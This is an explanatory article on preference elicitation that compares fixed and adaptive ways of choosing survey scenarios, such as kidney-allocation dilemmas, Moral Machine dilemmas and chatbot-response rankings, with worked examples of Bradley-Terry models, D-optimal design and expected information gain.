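# Adaptive versus fixed scenario selection in preference elicitation

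## Learning preferences from a limited number of scenarios

Preference elicitation means learning what a person wants, or judges to be right, from answers to a limited number of questions. Market researchers use it to find out which product features buyers care about, health researchers to compare services, and computer scientists to build people's moral views into software that allocates scarce goods. A survey can use a fixed set of questions, chosen before the first answer comes in, or adaptive selection, in which each question depends on the answers so far. Adaptive selection usually picks the question whose answer a statistical model of the person predicts with the least certainty.

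Much of the research on moral preferences uses a single format, a choice between two patients who both need the only available kidney:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Life years gained from the transplant | 20 | 10 |
| Years on the waiting list | 3 | 7 |
| Dependents | 0 | 2 |

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed online participants pairs of this kind, with four or five features per patient. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used eight features, including alcohol consumption and past violent crimes. Non-medical features belong in the list because earlier surveys found that members of the public treat them as morally relevant. An interview study, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), drew on those surveys for its own cases. On the paired format, Johnston,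 Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* that people struggle to put a number on how much they value something but can fairly reliably say which of two options they prefer.

### From answers to a model of the respondent

The person who answers is the respondent, and each pair is a scenario. To predict answers to new scenarios, researchers assume that the respondent acts as if scoring every patient with a utility function, *u*, and preferring the one with the higher score. The term does not imply utilitarian ethics. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, note that the score can just as well reflect a patient's past misbehaviour. Most studies take the utility function to be linear:

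$$u = w_1 \times \text{life years gained} + w_2 \times \text{years waiting} + w_3 \times \text{dependents}$$

The survey has to find the weights *w*. A respondent who applied fixed weights strictly would answer the same scenario the same way every time. Real people waver, so researchers add a response model, an assumed rule that links preferences to answers and includes some noise. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability:

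$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(A) - u(B))}}$$

Stanford's course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* show that, with linear utility, this amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two patients. In the example, A has 10 more life years, 4 fewer years of waiting and 2 fewer dependents. If the respondent's weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the gap in utility is 1.0 − 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.8, and the respondent picks A with a probability of 31%. Doubling all three weights keeps the ranking of patients the same but lowers that probability to 17%. The overall size of the weights therefore measures how consistent the respondent is, while their ratios measure how much each attribute matters to the respondent relative to the others.

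Some response models have separate parameters for how sharply a person responds to a difference in value and for the chance of a random answer, called the lapse rate. *TestBED* (2026), a software toolkit for designing experiments, uses such a model for a task in which people choose between a smaller sum today and 100 later. When the lapse rate is above zero, no single answer can completely rule out any set of preferences, so one careless click has a limited effect on the estimated preferences.

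The model starts with a prior, a probability for each possible set of weights. Each answer updates the prior to a posterior, the probabilities given all the answers so far. For example, suppose the respondent is equally likely to have the weights above or a set that favours medical benefit (0.2, 0.1 and 0.2). The probability of picking B is 69% with the weights above and 23% with the benefit-favouring weights. If the respondent picks B, the probability that they have the benefit-favouring weights falls from 50% to 25%. In practice the weights vary continuously, so nobody can list every candidate. The Stanford slides approximate the posterior with a normal distribution, whose spread shrinks as answers accumulate.

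Johnston and colleagues keep every combination of weights that fits the answers, within a fixed allowance for inconsistency, without assigning probabilities to the weights. They then judge each option by how well it does under the least favourable of these combinations.

A linear model assumes, for example, that ten extra life years have the same value whether they go to a patient with many dependents or to one with none. If a respondent reasons otherwise, the model is misspecified, and no choice of weights can reproduce their answers.

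### Why questions are scarce

The number of possible scenarios grows very quickly as features are added. Boerstler and colleagues counted 6,561 possible comparisons in their smaller study, which used four features, and 5,760,000 in their larger one, which used five. They asked each participant for 60 answers a day on ten days. A participant in the larger study who gave all 600 answers would have answered about one in 9,600 of the possible comparisons.

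Only 17 of 30 participants in the smaller study and 29 of 82 in the larger one gave all 600 answers they were asked for. *Moral Change or Noise?* asked for 300 answers over five sessions. Of its 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and 132 of those finished every session.

Patience seems to limit the number of scenarios more than money does, at least with online volunteers. Participants in the larger Boerstler study took 8.5 seconds on average for each repeated comparison, which comes to roughly three cents an answer at the 12 dollars an hour that Keswani and colleagues paid. Transplant surgeons' answers would cost more, and there are few surgeons to ask.

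Researchers disagree about how many questions a person can answer well in one sitting. Reynolds, Popova and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete choice experiments*, a primer on surveys of this type, cite some evidence that answers become noisier and more people drop out as the number of choices approaches 20. They add that the extra noise need not bias the results. They also report that tobacco control studies used between 4 and 24 choices, with a mean of about 10. By contrast, *How Much Credence Does It Take?*, a Swedish survey on beef that gave each respondent 22 choices, cites a reanalysis of five datasets that found no fatigue effect, and other work in which respondents learned to draw finer distinctions as they went along. A budget of 10 to 20 questions is therefore a convention with some evidence behind it, but nobody has shown it to be a hard limit.

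### Preferences have to hold in cases nobody asked about

With so few answers, almost every use of the learned preferences will involve a scenario the respondent never saw. The preferences need to be accurate on the target distribution, the mix of situations in which someone will use them. For a kidney programme, that means the patients who join its waiting list.

Survey scenarios can differ greatly from real cases. Keswani and colleagues drew most of their patients' features independently and uniformly, so a patient who worked 50 hours a week was as likely to have a poor medical outlook as a good one. Real waiting lists are unlikely to look like that. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), which fed weights from pairwise comparisons into an algorithm that matches donors with patients, advises against using its weights in a real exchange, partly because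 its comparisons allowed only two values for age. The paper also says that real patients and donors surely follow a different distribution from its simulated ones, but that there is no obvious reason why this would overturn its general conclusion.

The standard check is held-out accuracy, which is how often a model fitted to some of the answers correctly predicts the rest. *Moral Change or Noise?* trained individual models on 80% of each person's answers and tested them on the other 20%. Simulations allow a stricter test because researchers know the true weights of each artificial respondent, whereas they have no true weights to compare against for a human. In their 2024 simulations, Keswani and colleagues measured both accuracy on 1,000 new comparisons and the distance between the learned weights and the true ones.

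If the held-out questions come from the same uniform draw as the training questions, high accuracy on them is little evidence that the model would do well on a real waiting list. Adaptive selection tends to collect questions where the choice is close, so testing a model on leftover adaptive questions would understate its accuracy. A fair comparison should use the same separate test set for every method.

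Some surveys don't need to estimate every preference accurately. Johnston and colleagues wanted to recommend one of 25 policies for allocating critical-care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic, so errors in the weights were harmless as long as the right policy still ranked first.

### One person or a population

A survey can aim to learn the preferences of one person or of a whole population, and these goals call for different questions. In the larger Boerstler study, participants split 53 to 47 on one pair, yet the average participant gave their own usual answer 86% of the time. A model of the population can predict answers to that pair little better than chance, but a model of an individual could learn that person's usual answer.

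People are more alike over the full range of cases. In the larger study, logistic models of different participants agreed on average on 78% of all possible comparisons, while models of the same participant on different days agreed on 83%. This small gap probably understates how much people differ, because the same-person models had only one session of data each. Even for simulated respondents who followed a rule without lapses, agreement reached only 89%.

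In *Moral Change or Noise?*, models fitted to one person predicted that person's answers better than a language model, GPT-2, trained on everyone's pooled answers. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models differed in type as well as in training data. Johnston and colleagues also found that respondents varied, with 128 of the 193 giving a sequence of answers to the adaptive questions that no one else gave.

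Researchers who want to estimate a population average can spread the scenarios over many people and ask each person only a few, so the limit on questions is less severe. They can still select scenarios adaptively. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) does this and also adjusts the number of options in each question to reduce the burden on respondents, though its evidence comes from numerical simulations. Adaptive selection matters more for estimating an individual's preferences, because one person with limited patience has to answer all the questions.

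### Four ways to choose the scenarios

The simplest method is a fixed set, in which a researcher hand-picks scenarios that seem revealing and gives everyone the same list. Boerstler and colleagues picked six of their comparisons this way, three they expected to divide people and three they did not. A questionnaire by the psychologist Kris Kirby is the equivalent in research on patience with money.

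Software can also choose the fixed set. The researcher specifies a design criterion, which measures how much the whole set is expected to reveal, and the software searches for the set that scores best. One common criterion, D-optimality, favours questions that shrink the volume of the posterior, which discourages near-duplicate questions.

Random selection draws scenarios from a pool by chance. The Moral Machine, a very large online survey about accidents with self-driving cars, randomly varied the features of its dilemmas. Boerstler and colleagues did the same for most of their 60 daily comparisons. This method needs no model of the respondent and does not deliberately exclude any part of the pool.

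Adaptive selection updates the posterior after every answer, then asks the candidate question with the highest selection score. That score is often the expected information gain, the average amount by which an answer should reduce uncertainty about the preferences. *Step-DAD* (Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an online survey that homes in on the questions relevant to each individual. The calculation can be done in advance. Johnston and colleagues worked out the best next question for all of the roughly 29,500 possible sequences of earlier answers and stored the results in a table before anyone took the survey. The selection was still adaptive because each respondent's path through the table depended on their answers.

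### What adaptive selection has to beat

Many studies that report a gain from adaptive selection compare it only with random selection. These include the 2024 simulations by Keswani and colleagues and the experiment by Johnston and colleagues, which gave each respondent ten adaptive and ten random questions from a pool of 300 pairs. *Active Inference with People* (2026) compares its adaptive method with a "static" one, a label that can mislead because the static questions were assigned at random rather than selected by design.

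Random selection is a weak baseline because many random pairs have an obvious winner, and predictable answers reveal little about a respondent's preferences. In *Active Inference with People*, the adaptive method used the easiest and the hardest tasks less often. A fixed set can provide some of that benefit if its designer removes the obvious cases beforehand. Only adaptation can provide the rest, which comes from cases that are obvious for one respondent and hard for another.

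Reynolds and colleagues, however, report that random draws are only slightly less efficient than carefully balanced fixed designs. If so, showing that an adaptive method beats random selection would come close to showing that it beats a fixed set. But that finding concerns average effects across many respondents. For modelling individuals, the primer leans towards a balanced design, because a person shown random draws may never see some of the feature values.

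*Deep Adaptive Design* (2021) is useful here because it tested several baselines side by side. One of its tasks was a simulated survey of 20 questions about money now or later. The other had nothing to do with preferences and used 30 measurements to locate two hidden signal sources. The figures are lower-bound estimates of the information gained, and higher is better:

| Way of choosing | Money questions | Signal sources |
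|---|---|---|
| Random selection | – | 8.30 |
| Hand-picked fixed set | 1.86 | – |
| Computed fixed set | 2.52 | 8.84 |
| Weakest adaptive method | 3.50 | 8.78 |
| Strongest adaptive method | 5.02 | 10.93 |

On the money questions, every adaptive method beat both fixed sets by a wide margin. However, the simulated respondents followed the response model exactly, which is the best case for adaptation. In both tasks, the best method's lead over a computed fixed set was about a fifth smaller than its lead over the baseline that needs the least computation. In the search for signal sources, one adaptive method gained more than random selection but did no better than a list computed in advance, which a comparison with random selection alone would not have shown.

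If the response model is right, the best adaptive procedure can never do worse than the best fixed set, because it can ignore the answers and ask the questions in that set. Procedures used in practice fall short of the best. Many choose each question only for its immediate gain, which Hedman and colleagues describe as short-sighted. Johnston and colleagues cite earlier work showing that their method guarantees a better recommendation when it chooses questions one at a time than when it chooses them all at once. Their study of 193 respondents could not confirm this, because no respondent answered ten questions that the method had computed in advance.

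## How fixed scenario sets are built and what they cover

To build a fixed set, a researcher first lists the features and chooses a few levels, or possible values, for each one. The number of levels limits what the researcher can learn. If the patients in the scenarios have waited either one year or nine, the answers show whether respondents favour those who have waited longer, but not whether the earlier years of waiting count for more than the later ones. A third level in the middle lets the researcher test this.

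### Combining the levels

A full factorial design contains every combination of levels. Five features with three levels each give 3⁵ = 243 patients, who can form 29,403 different pairs. That is far more than one person can answer, so researchers usually use a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations.

A fractional factorial design uses a rule to pick the fraction. Suppose the features are life years gained, waiting time, dependents, age and weekly drinking, each with levels numbered 0, 1 and 2. The researcher writes out all 27 combinations of the first three features. She sets each patient's age level to the sum of the life-years and waiting levels, and the drinking level to the sum of the life-years and dependents levels, subtracting 3 from any sum above 2. For example, a patient at level 1 for life years and level 2 for waiting gets age level 0. Among the 27 patients, every level of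 every feature appears nine times, and any two levels of different features appear together exactly three times. The features are therefore uncorrelated, so a linear model can separate the effects of all five.

One simple method pairs each patient with a second one, made by moving every feature up one level, or from the top level back to the bottom. This produces 27 pairs that differ on every feature.

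Using fewer patients makes it harder to measure interactions, where the value of one feature depends on another. Under the rule above, a patient's life-years and waiting levels determine the age level. If a respondent gives special credit to certain combinations of life-years and waiting time, part of that credit will look like an effect of age. An analyst could separate the two effects by using the full set of 243 patients.

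### Removing some cases and adding others

A factorial rule can produce impossible scenarios, such as a 19-year-old who has spent 20 years on the waiting list. Removing them spares respondents some confusion, but without young patients who have had long waits, age and waiting time are correlated across the set. Their effects are then harder to separate in the answers.

Researchers also remove questions with an obvious answer. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, a survey about self-driving cars, never offered a choice between a severe injury and a minor one, because the researchers expected participants to always avoid the severe injury, whatever else differed between the options. This made room for questions about other considerations, such as whether the car obeys the law, but the survey cannot show how much law-breaking people would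 accept to reduce a severe injury to a minor one.

Designers usually add hand-picked hard cases last. A transplant survey might include a heavy drinker with three small children, because a random draw could easily miss that conflict. Such cases help show where a person's choice changes, but they make the set harder than the target distribution, so it is better to report accuracy on them separately.

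### Letting software choose the set

Optimal design replaces the factorial rule with a design criterion such as D-optimality. For the linear model with Bradley-Terry answers, Stanford's slides measure the information in one comparison by *p*(1 − *p*)*xx*ᵀ. Here *x* is the list of differences between the two patients' features, and *p* is the probability that the respondent picks A. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) peaks at 0.25 when the answer is a coin toss and falls towards zero as it becomes predictable. Adding up the comparisons gives the information matrix:

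$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i x_i^\top$$

D-optimality shrinks the posterior by maximising the determinant of this matrix, det *M*. Take a respondent who gives a weight of 1 to each of two features, and compare three ways of spending two questions:

| Pair of questions | Differences on the two features | det *M* |
|---|---|---|
| The same question twice | (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 0 |
| One feature at a time | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.039 |
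| Both features at once | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0.105 |

Repeating a question about the first feature gives no information about the second weight, so the determinant is zero. Varying both features at once does best because each answer then gives information about both weights, even though the answer to the (1, 1) question is 88% predictable.

Other criteria use the same matrix. A-optimality minimises the average variance of the estimated weights, while E-optimality improves the estimate of the combination of weights that the set measures least precisely.

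All of these criteria depend on the probabilities *p*, which in turn depend on the weights the survey is supposed to find. A researcher can guess the weights from a pilot study, average over a prior, or leave the weights out and treat every question as if its answer were equally uncertain. With any of these approaches, the researcher still can't tell which questions will be obvious to a particular person.

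### Optimal design for ranked lists

Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, extended this approach to questions in which a person ranks several items. Their method, Dope, collects the feature differences between all pairs of items in list *i* into a matrix *A*ᵢ. It then works out what share π(*i*) of the questions each list should receive:

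$$\pi_* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \log\det\Big(\sum_i \pi(i)\,A_i A_i^\top\Big)$$

During the survey, the software draws lists at random in these proportions. Mukherjee and colleagues replaced the unknown probabilities in the formula with a lower bound, which weakens the method's guarantee by a constant factor. The formula also does not use respondents' answers, so the whole calculation can run before the survey begins.

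Their main theorem generalises a 1960 result by the statisticians Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz. It shows that the shares with the largest determinant also minimise the greatest prediction uncertainty over all the lists in the pool. There is always a solution that uses at most *d*(*d* + 1)/2 different lists, where *d* is the number of features. With five features, 15 different lists are enough, however large the pool, though a survey may need to ask about them many times.

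A large pool can make uniform random selection inefficient. Mukherjee and colleagues give an example in which only one list carries information about a certain feature. In a pool of 1,000 lists, random selection asks about that list once every 1,000 questions on average, whereas the optimal design uses it for a substantial share of questions.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested Dope on 2,000 questions from Nectar, a dataset of chatbot answers. It needed 150 rankings to get as many pairs in the right order as its closest competitor did with 500. On 2,000 questions from Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses, Dope needed 300 comparisons and its closest competitor needed 1,000. The competitors included random selection and APO, a greedy method that targets the largest remaining uncertainty. They also tried a more adaptive version of Dope and saw no benefit when the questions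 were pairs.

These results are encouraging for fixed designs, but the simulated answers came from the same response model that the method used to learn from them. The simulations also gave everyone the same weights, so they could not show how much adaptation helps when people differ. The theory also assumes small weights and features. Within its limits, no answer to a pairwise question is more than 88% predictable, so an adaptive method has no completely wasted questions to avoid.

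### The Moral Machine's sampling scheme

A design can also fix the types of question in advance and randomize their details. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) gave users sessions of 13 dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes. Each session included two dilemmas for each of six dimensions (species, social value, gender, age, fitness and the number of lives at stake) and one completely random dilemma. A user's earlier choices did not affect which dilemmas came next.

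The software built each dilemma to isolate the dimension being tested. In an age dilemma, for example, it matched each character with an older one of the same gender, such as a girl with an elderly woman. It then randomly varied whether the car had to swerve, whether one of the groups was in the car and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. These rules allow about 26 million distinct dilemmas, not counting the completely random ones.

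The quota of two per dimension matters because the dimensions differ greatly in size. The researchers counted 1,168,629 character combinations for the number of lives and only 791 for gender. If the software had drawn evenly from all the combinations, a gender dilemma would have come up about once in 1,800 questions, but the quota guaranteed two in every complete session.

Awad and colleagues collected 39.61 million decisions, fewer than two per possible dilemma, so they compared averages instead of answers to individual dilemmas. For example, the probability of sparing young characters was 49 percentage points higher than that of sparing old ones, averaged over everything else. They found three clusters among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, and the preference for the young was much weaker in the cluster they called Eastern. Dilemmas were generated the same way for users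 in every country, so a different mix of questions probably doesn't explain this gap. Differences in who chose to visit the website could still contribute to it.

Two dilemmas per dimension are enough for group averages but far too few to model one person.

The same website also offered a strictly fixed set of three classic trolley problems, shown in random order. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* compared the answers of 70,000 people who had completed all three. Researchers could compare countries case by case, but only on these three cases.

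### OpenAI's list of prompts

OpenAI used a pool of prompts it had selected in advance to consult the public about how its models should behave. In *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their choices. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) report in *CoVal* that they seeded the prompts with principles from the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on intended model behaviour. They picked principles on which people could reasonably differ, such as "Be empathetic" and "Avoid overstepping". After cleaning, 986 prompts remained, with about 17 participants each.

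Because the prompts and responses were fixed, OpenAI could have a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure depends partly on the ranking model, since another model might apply the Model Spec differently. OpenAI released the dataset, so outsiders can repeat the comparison with their own model.

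### Reusing the answers

Hitzig and colleagues asked participants to write and rate criteria for a good response to each prompt. A few months later, they tested these criteria by generating new responses to 140 of the prompts and recruiting 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones. In both groups, participants preferred the response that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time. The team also used the criteria to compare models in the GPT-5 family.

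Other researchers have reused the Moral Machine's answers or its method of generating dilemmas. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* took the answers of 51,122 people who had completed all 13 dilemmas and counted how often each person had followed the principles of different ethical theories. This required a new model of the respondents but no new questions. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* used the method to generate 50,000 new dilemmas and put them to chatbots. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* later did the same with a wider range of language models to see how updates affected their choices.

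Adaptively selected data may transfer less well to other models, because one model's uncertainty determined what the data contain. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace tested this on language tasks such as text classification in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2019). A different model trained on the data the first had selected did not consistently do better than when it was trained on randomly drawn data. The models were much smaller than today's and the tasks were not preference surveys, so the result suggests a risk for preference elicitation but doesn't show how large the loss would be.

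Choosing questions adaptively can also complicate the statistics. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) propose an algorithm that finishes by asking all its selected questions again. The standard confidence bound behind their guarantee requires that earlier answers not influence which questions are asked, and the second round meets that condition. A Bayesian posterior does not need the repeat if the response model is correct.

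Data from a fixed set of questions are not necessarily reusable. Fifteen questions that are optimal for a linear model of five features may provide almost no information about interactions, so a researcher who later suspects one would have to go back to the respondents. A larger factorial or random set requires more questions at the start but gives the researcher more scope to change the model later.

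### What the curators miss

A fixed set can only cover what its builders thought of, and adding dilemmas in the same format will not reveal a problem with the format itself. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the Moral Machine made people choose which group would die. They asked about general policies instead, and concluded that the trolley-style format had created the apparent preference for treating lives unequally.

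Awad and colleagues replied with data from an optional page where users could set a slider for each preference, choosing the middle if they wanted equal treatment. According to *How morally egalitarian are we?* in the science magazine Cosmos, users still showed clear preferences for saving humans, more lives, the young and the law-abiding. The sliders started at positions based on each user's earlier choices, which may have biased the results towards the original findings. The reply is fairly convincing for those four preferences but less so for the other five.

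OpenAI acknowledges that its selection of prompts shaped the feedback. Because the prompts were based on the Model Spec, concerns that the document had overlooked were less likely to come up. Participants could raise such concerns by writing their own criteria, but no other participant saw or rated them. An adaptive survey would have presented promising new criteria to later participants.

### Questions with predictable answers

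A fixed set gives every respondent the same questions, even when some of the answers are predictable. For example, it might include a pair in which patient A would gain 20 more life years than patient B but has four fewer dependents. Under the two sets of weights from the earlier kidney example, the respondent who cares most about dependents would choose each patient half the time, while the one who favours medical benefit would choose A 96% of the time. The question would therefore yield less than a sixth as much information about the second respondent.

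Zhao and Jun found a related problem when they tested selection methods on real labels from Anthropic's helpful and harmless (HH) dataset, which Mukherjee and colleagues had used for simulations. They added 50 pairs at a time and averaged the results over 50 runs. D-optimal selection did well early on, then improved little. Uncertainty sampling, which always selects the pairs closest to a tie, lagged at first and caught up later. Their own method combines the two selection criteria and did best throughout.

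The paper attributes the stall to D-optimal design being non-adaptive and ignoring the labels. That is not quite accurate for the version tested, whose formula uses the current estimate to calculate *p*(1 − *p*), so earlier answers do have some influence. The experiment therefore did not test a list written entirely in advance. The paper's more general explanation is more convincing. D-optimality depends on how wide the uncertainty about a utility gap is, regardless of whether the sign of the gap is already clear. If the gap lies between 2 and 6, the respondent prefers A, and narrowing the range will not change the prediction. A gap between −0.5 and 0.5 is known more precisely, but the preference is still uncertain.

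Zhao and Jun also give an example where each question tests one feature, and one feature has a small weight while the rest have large ones. A method based only on width uses every question about equally often, much as a fixed schedule would. With ten features and a smallest weight of 0.1, it needs on the order of 1,000 answers to get every preference right. Their method needs on the order of 110, because it drops each question once the answer is clear.

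The practical difference on the HH data was smaller. When the trained models were used to pick the best of eight chatbot responses, the new method had a modest advantage over D-optimal selection, and some of the comparisons' confidence intervals included zero.

Broad coverage also has a clear advantage in one of their simulations, which used 60 easy pairs and 40 close calls that all differed in nearly the same way. Uncertainty sampling kept selecting the close calls and rarely selected other pairs. Even after 20,000 answers, it had confidently determined far fewer of the 100 preferences than the other methods, including random selection.

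## How an adaptive method chooses the next scenario

Adaptive selection runs as a short loop:

1. Start with the prior.
2. Give every candidate scenario a selection score based on the current probabilities.
3. Ask the scenario with the highest score.
4. Update the posterior. Multiply the probability of each set of preferences by the chance it gave to the observed answer, then rescale so that the results add up to 1.
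5. Return to step 2 with the posterior as the new prior, until the question budget runs out or a stopping rule ends the survey.

Only steps 2 and 3 are specific to adaptive selection. Keswani and colleagues ran random selection and two adaptive methods in the same simulation loop, changing only the sampling step. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), the random version also updates its model after every answer. This separates the benefit of choosing good questions from the benefit of having a good model. A study that analyzed the random survey's answers more crudely would mix the two.

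### Expected information gain

The most common selection score is expected information gain (EIG), which the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956, as *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) recounts. It measures uncertainty by entropy, *H*. If the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*ᵢ, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, an answer that is 90% predictable has 0.469 bits, and an answer that is certain has 0 bits.

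Write *θ* for the respondent's preferences, *q* for a question and *y* for the answer. The information gained is the drop in entropy from before the answer to after it. Nobody knows the answer in advance, so EIG averages over the possible answers, weighted by their predicted probabilities:

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H(\theta \mid y, q)\big]$$

To calculate this directly, the software would have to work out a new posterior for every candidate and every possible answer, which means 600 updates for a pool of 300 pairs. Bayes' rule offers a shortcut. The formula above is the average of log₂ *p*(*θ* | *y*, *q*)/*p*(*θ*), and by Bayes' rule that ratio equals *p*(*y* | *θ*, *q*)/*p*(*y* | *q*). Substituting one for the other gives

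$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(y \mid q) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(y \mid \theta, q)\big]$$

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues built their method on this version in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011). It needs only the current posterior and the entropy of a binary answer, which is easy to compute.

The first term is the entropy of the predicted answer. The second is the average entropy that would remain if the respondent's preferences were already known. This remaining entropy is noise, and an answer that is mostly noise provides little information about the preferences, even if it is hard to predict. A question therefore scores well when each possible set of preferences makes one answer very likely, but the likely answer differs between sets.

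*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a game in which software has to guess the identity of a famous person. The answer to "Is this person European?" has a predicted entropy of 0.97 bits, of which 0.17 would remain if the person's identity were known, so the question scores 0.80. The answer to whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has a predicted entropy of 0.89 bits, but 0.88 would remain if the identity were known, so that question scores only 0.01.

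### Three rules and three pairs

Suppose a respondent follows one of three rules when choosing between kidney patients. Rule A looks only at life years gained, rule B only at waiting time and rule C only at dependents. The prior gives rule A a probability of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. Whatever the rule, the respondent gives the opposite answer 10% of the time. The software can choose from three pairs, with each patient's life years, years waiting and dependents listed in that order:

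| Pair | First patient | Second patient | Rules that favour the first | Chance of choosing the first | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years pair | 20, 3, 0 | 10, 7, 2 | A | 50% | 0.531 |
| Waiting pair | 10, 7, 0 | 20, 3, 2 | B | 30% | 0.412 |
| Easy pair | 20, 7, 2 | 10, 3, 0 | A, B and C | 90% | 0 |

The life-years pair separates rule A from the other two. Respondents who follow rule A choose the first patient 90% of the time, and those who follow rule B or C do so 10% of the time. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the predicted answer has an entropy of 1 bit. If the rule were known, the 10% chance of a flip would still leave 0.469 bits, so the answer is expected to provide 0.531 bits of information about the rule.

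For the waiting pair, the chance of choosing the first patient is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. The entropy is 0.881 bits, and subtracting 0.469 leaves a score of 0.412. The easy pair scores zero if the respondent follows one of the three rules, because all three agree on it and only flips make its answer uncertain.

The original formula gives the same result. The prior has an entropy of 1.5 bits. If the respondent chooses the first patient in the life-years pair, the posterior becomes 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 for rules A, B and C, with an entropy of 0.569 bits. If the respondent chooses the second patient, it becomes 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45, with an entropy of 1.369 bits. The two answers are equally likely, so the expected entropy is 0.969 bits, an expected gain of 0.531 bits. The actual gain is 0.931 bits if the respondent chooses the first patient and 0.131 bits if they choose the second.

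The best next question also depends on the previous answer. After a choice that fits rule A, another life-years pair scores 0.211 and a waiting pair scores 0.115, so the software tests rule A again in case the first answer was a flip. After the opposite choice, a waiting pair scores 0.526 and another life-years pair scores 0.211, so the software next tries to separate rule B from rule C.

Over two questions, this adaptive plan yields 0.900 bits on average. The best fixed list, one life-years pair followed by one waiting pair, yields 0.852. Adaptation adds about 6% here because the fixed list's second question is about waiting time even when the first answer has made rule A very likely.

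### Other scores on the same pairs

Flips are equally common on every pair in this example, so the second term of EIG is always 0.469 and the ranking depends only on the first term. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the pair closest to a tie, uses only that first term.

This shortcut fails under the Bradley-Terry model, where answers become noisier as the two patients' utilities get closer. Suppose the options include a near-tie, a pair so evenly matched that each rule's favourite is chosen only 51% of the time. Rule A favours the first patient, and rules B and C favour the second. The predicted answer is 50:50, so uncertainty sampling ranks the near-tie level with the life-years pair. But the near-tie's EIG is only 0.0003 bits, because the answer would be almost as unpredictable if the rule were known.

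One of the two adaptive methods that Keswani and colleagues tested fits a single boundary between the two answers and asks next about the pair nearest to it. It does not keep a posterior over other possible boundaries.

Houlsby and colleagues called their method Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD). It draws samples from the posterior, treats each as a possible respondent, and looks for questions where the samples give confident but different predictions. Its score for a question is the EIG about the model's parameters. Four samples that match the prior (two for rule A, one for B and one for C) give the same 0.531 for the life-years pair.

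An older method, query by committee, also draws samples but only counts how many favor each option. On the near-tie, two samples favor one option and two favor the other, so the method treats it as maximum disagreement even though none of the samples favors its option strongly.

Volume removal is a popular score in robotics, where it helps a robot learn how its user wants it to move. It treats the possible preferences as a region and favors the question whose answer is expected to remove the most from it. This makes sense when answers are perfectly reliable, because each answer rules out all the preferences inconsistent with it. Noisy answers only reduce the weight of each possibility, so the score is the total weight that an answer is expected to remove before the software rescales the probabilities. If *p* is the predicted chance of choosing the first patient, the score is 1 − *p*² − (1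 − *p*)². For questions with two options, volume removal therefore ranks candidates exactly as uncertainty sampling does.

| Pair | Uncertainty sampling | Committee vote | Volume removal | EIG (BALD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years pair | 1.000 | 2 to 2 | 0.50 | 0.531 |
| Waiting pair | 0.881 | 1 to 3 | 0.42 | 0.412 |
| Easy pair | 0.469 | 4 to 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Near-tie | 1.000 | 2 to 2 | 0.50 | 0.0003 |

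*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) showed that a question with identical options always gets the highest possible volume-removal score. Each rule gives either answer a 50% chance, so any answer halves the weight of every rule, and rescaling restores the original probabilities. Because the probabilities don't change, the same question gets the lowest possible score under EIG.

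Volume removal has worked in practice because its search for the highest-scoring question usually gets stuck on some other question before it reaches a pair of identical options. Even so, it can produce questions that people can't answer. For example, a robot that knows only that its user wants a speed between 0 and 10 metres per second would ask them to choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

### How much the noise term matters

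Bıyık and colleagues compared EIG with volume removal on four simulated robot tasks, each with 100 artificial users. Learning was faster with EIG on all four. The users also gave fewer wrong answers with EIG than with volume removal, especially early on. The error rate with EIG was only slightly lower than with random questions, so most of the difference in difficulty came from volume removal choosing unusually hard questions.

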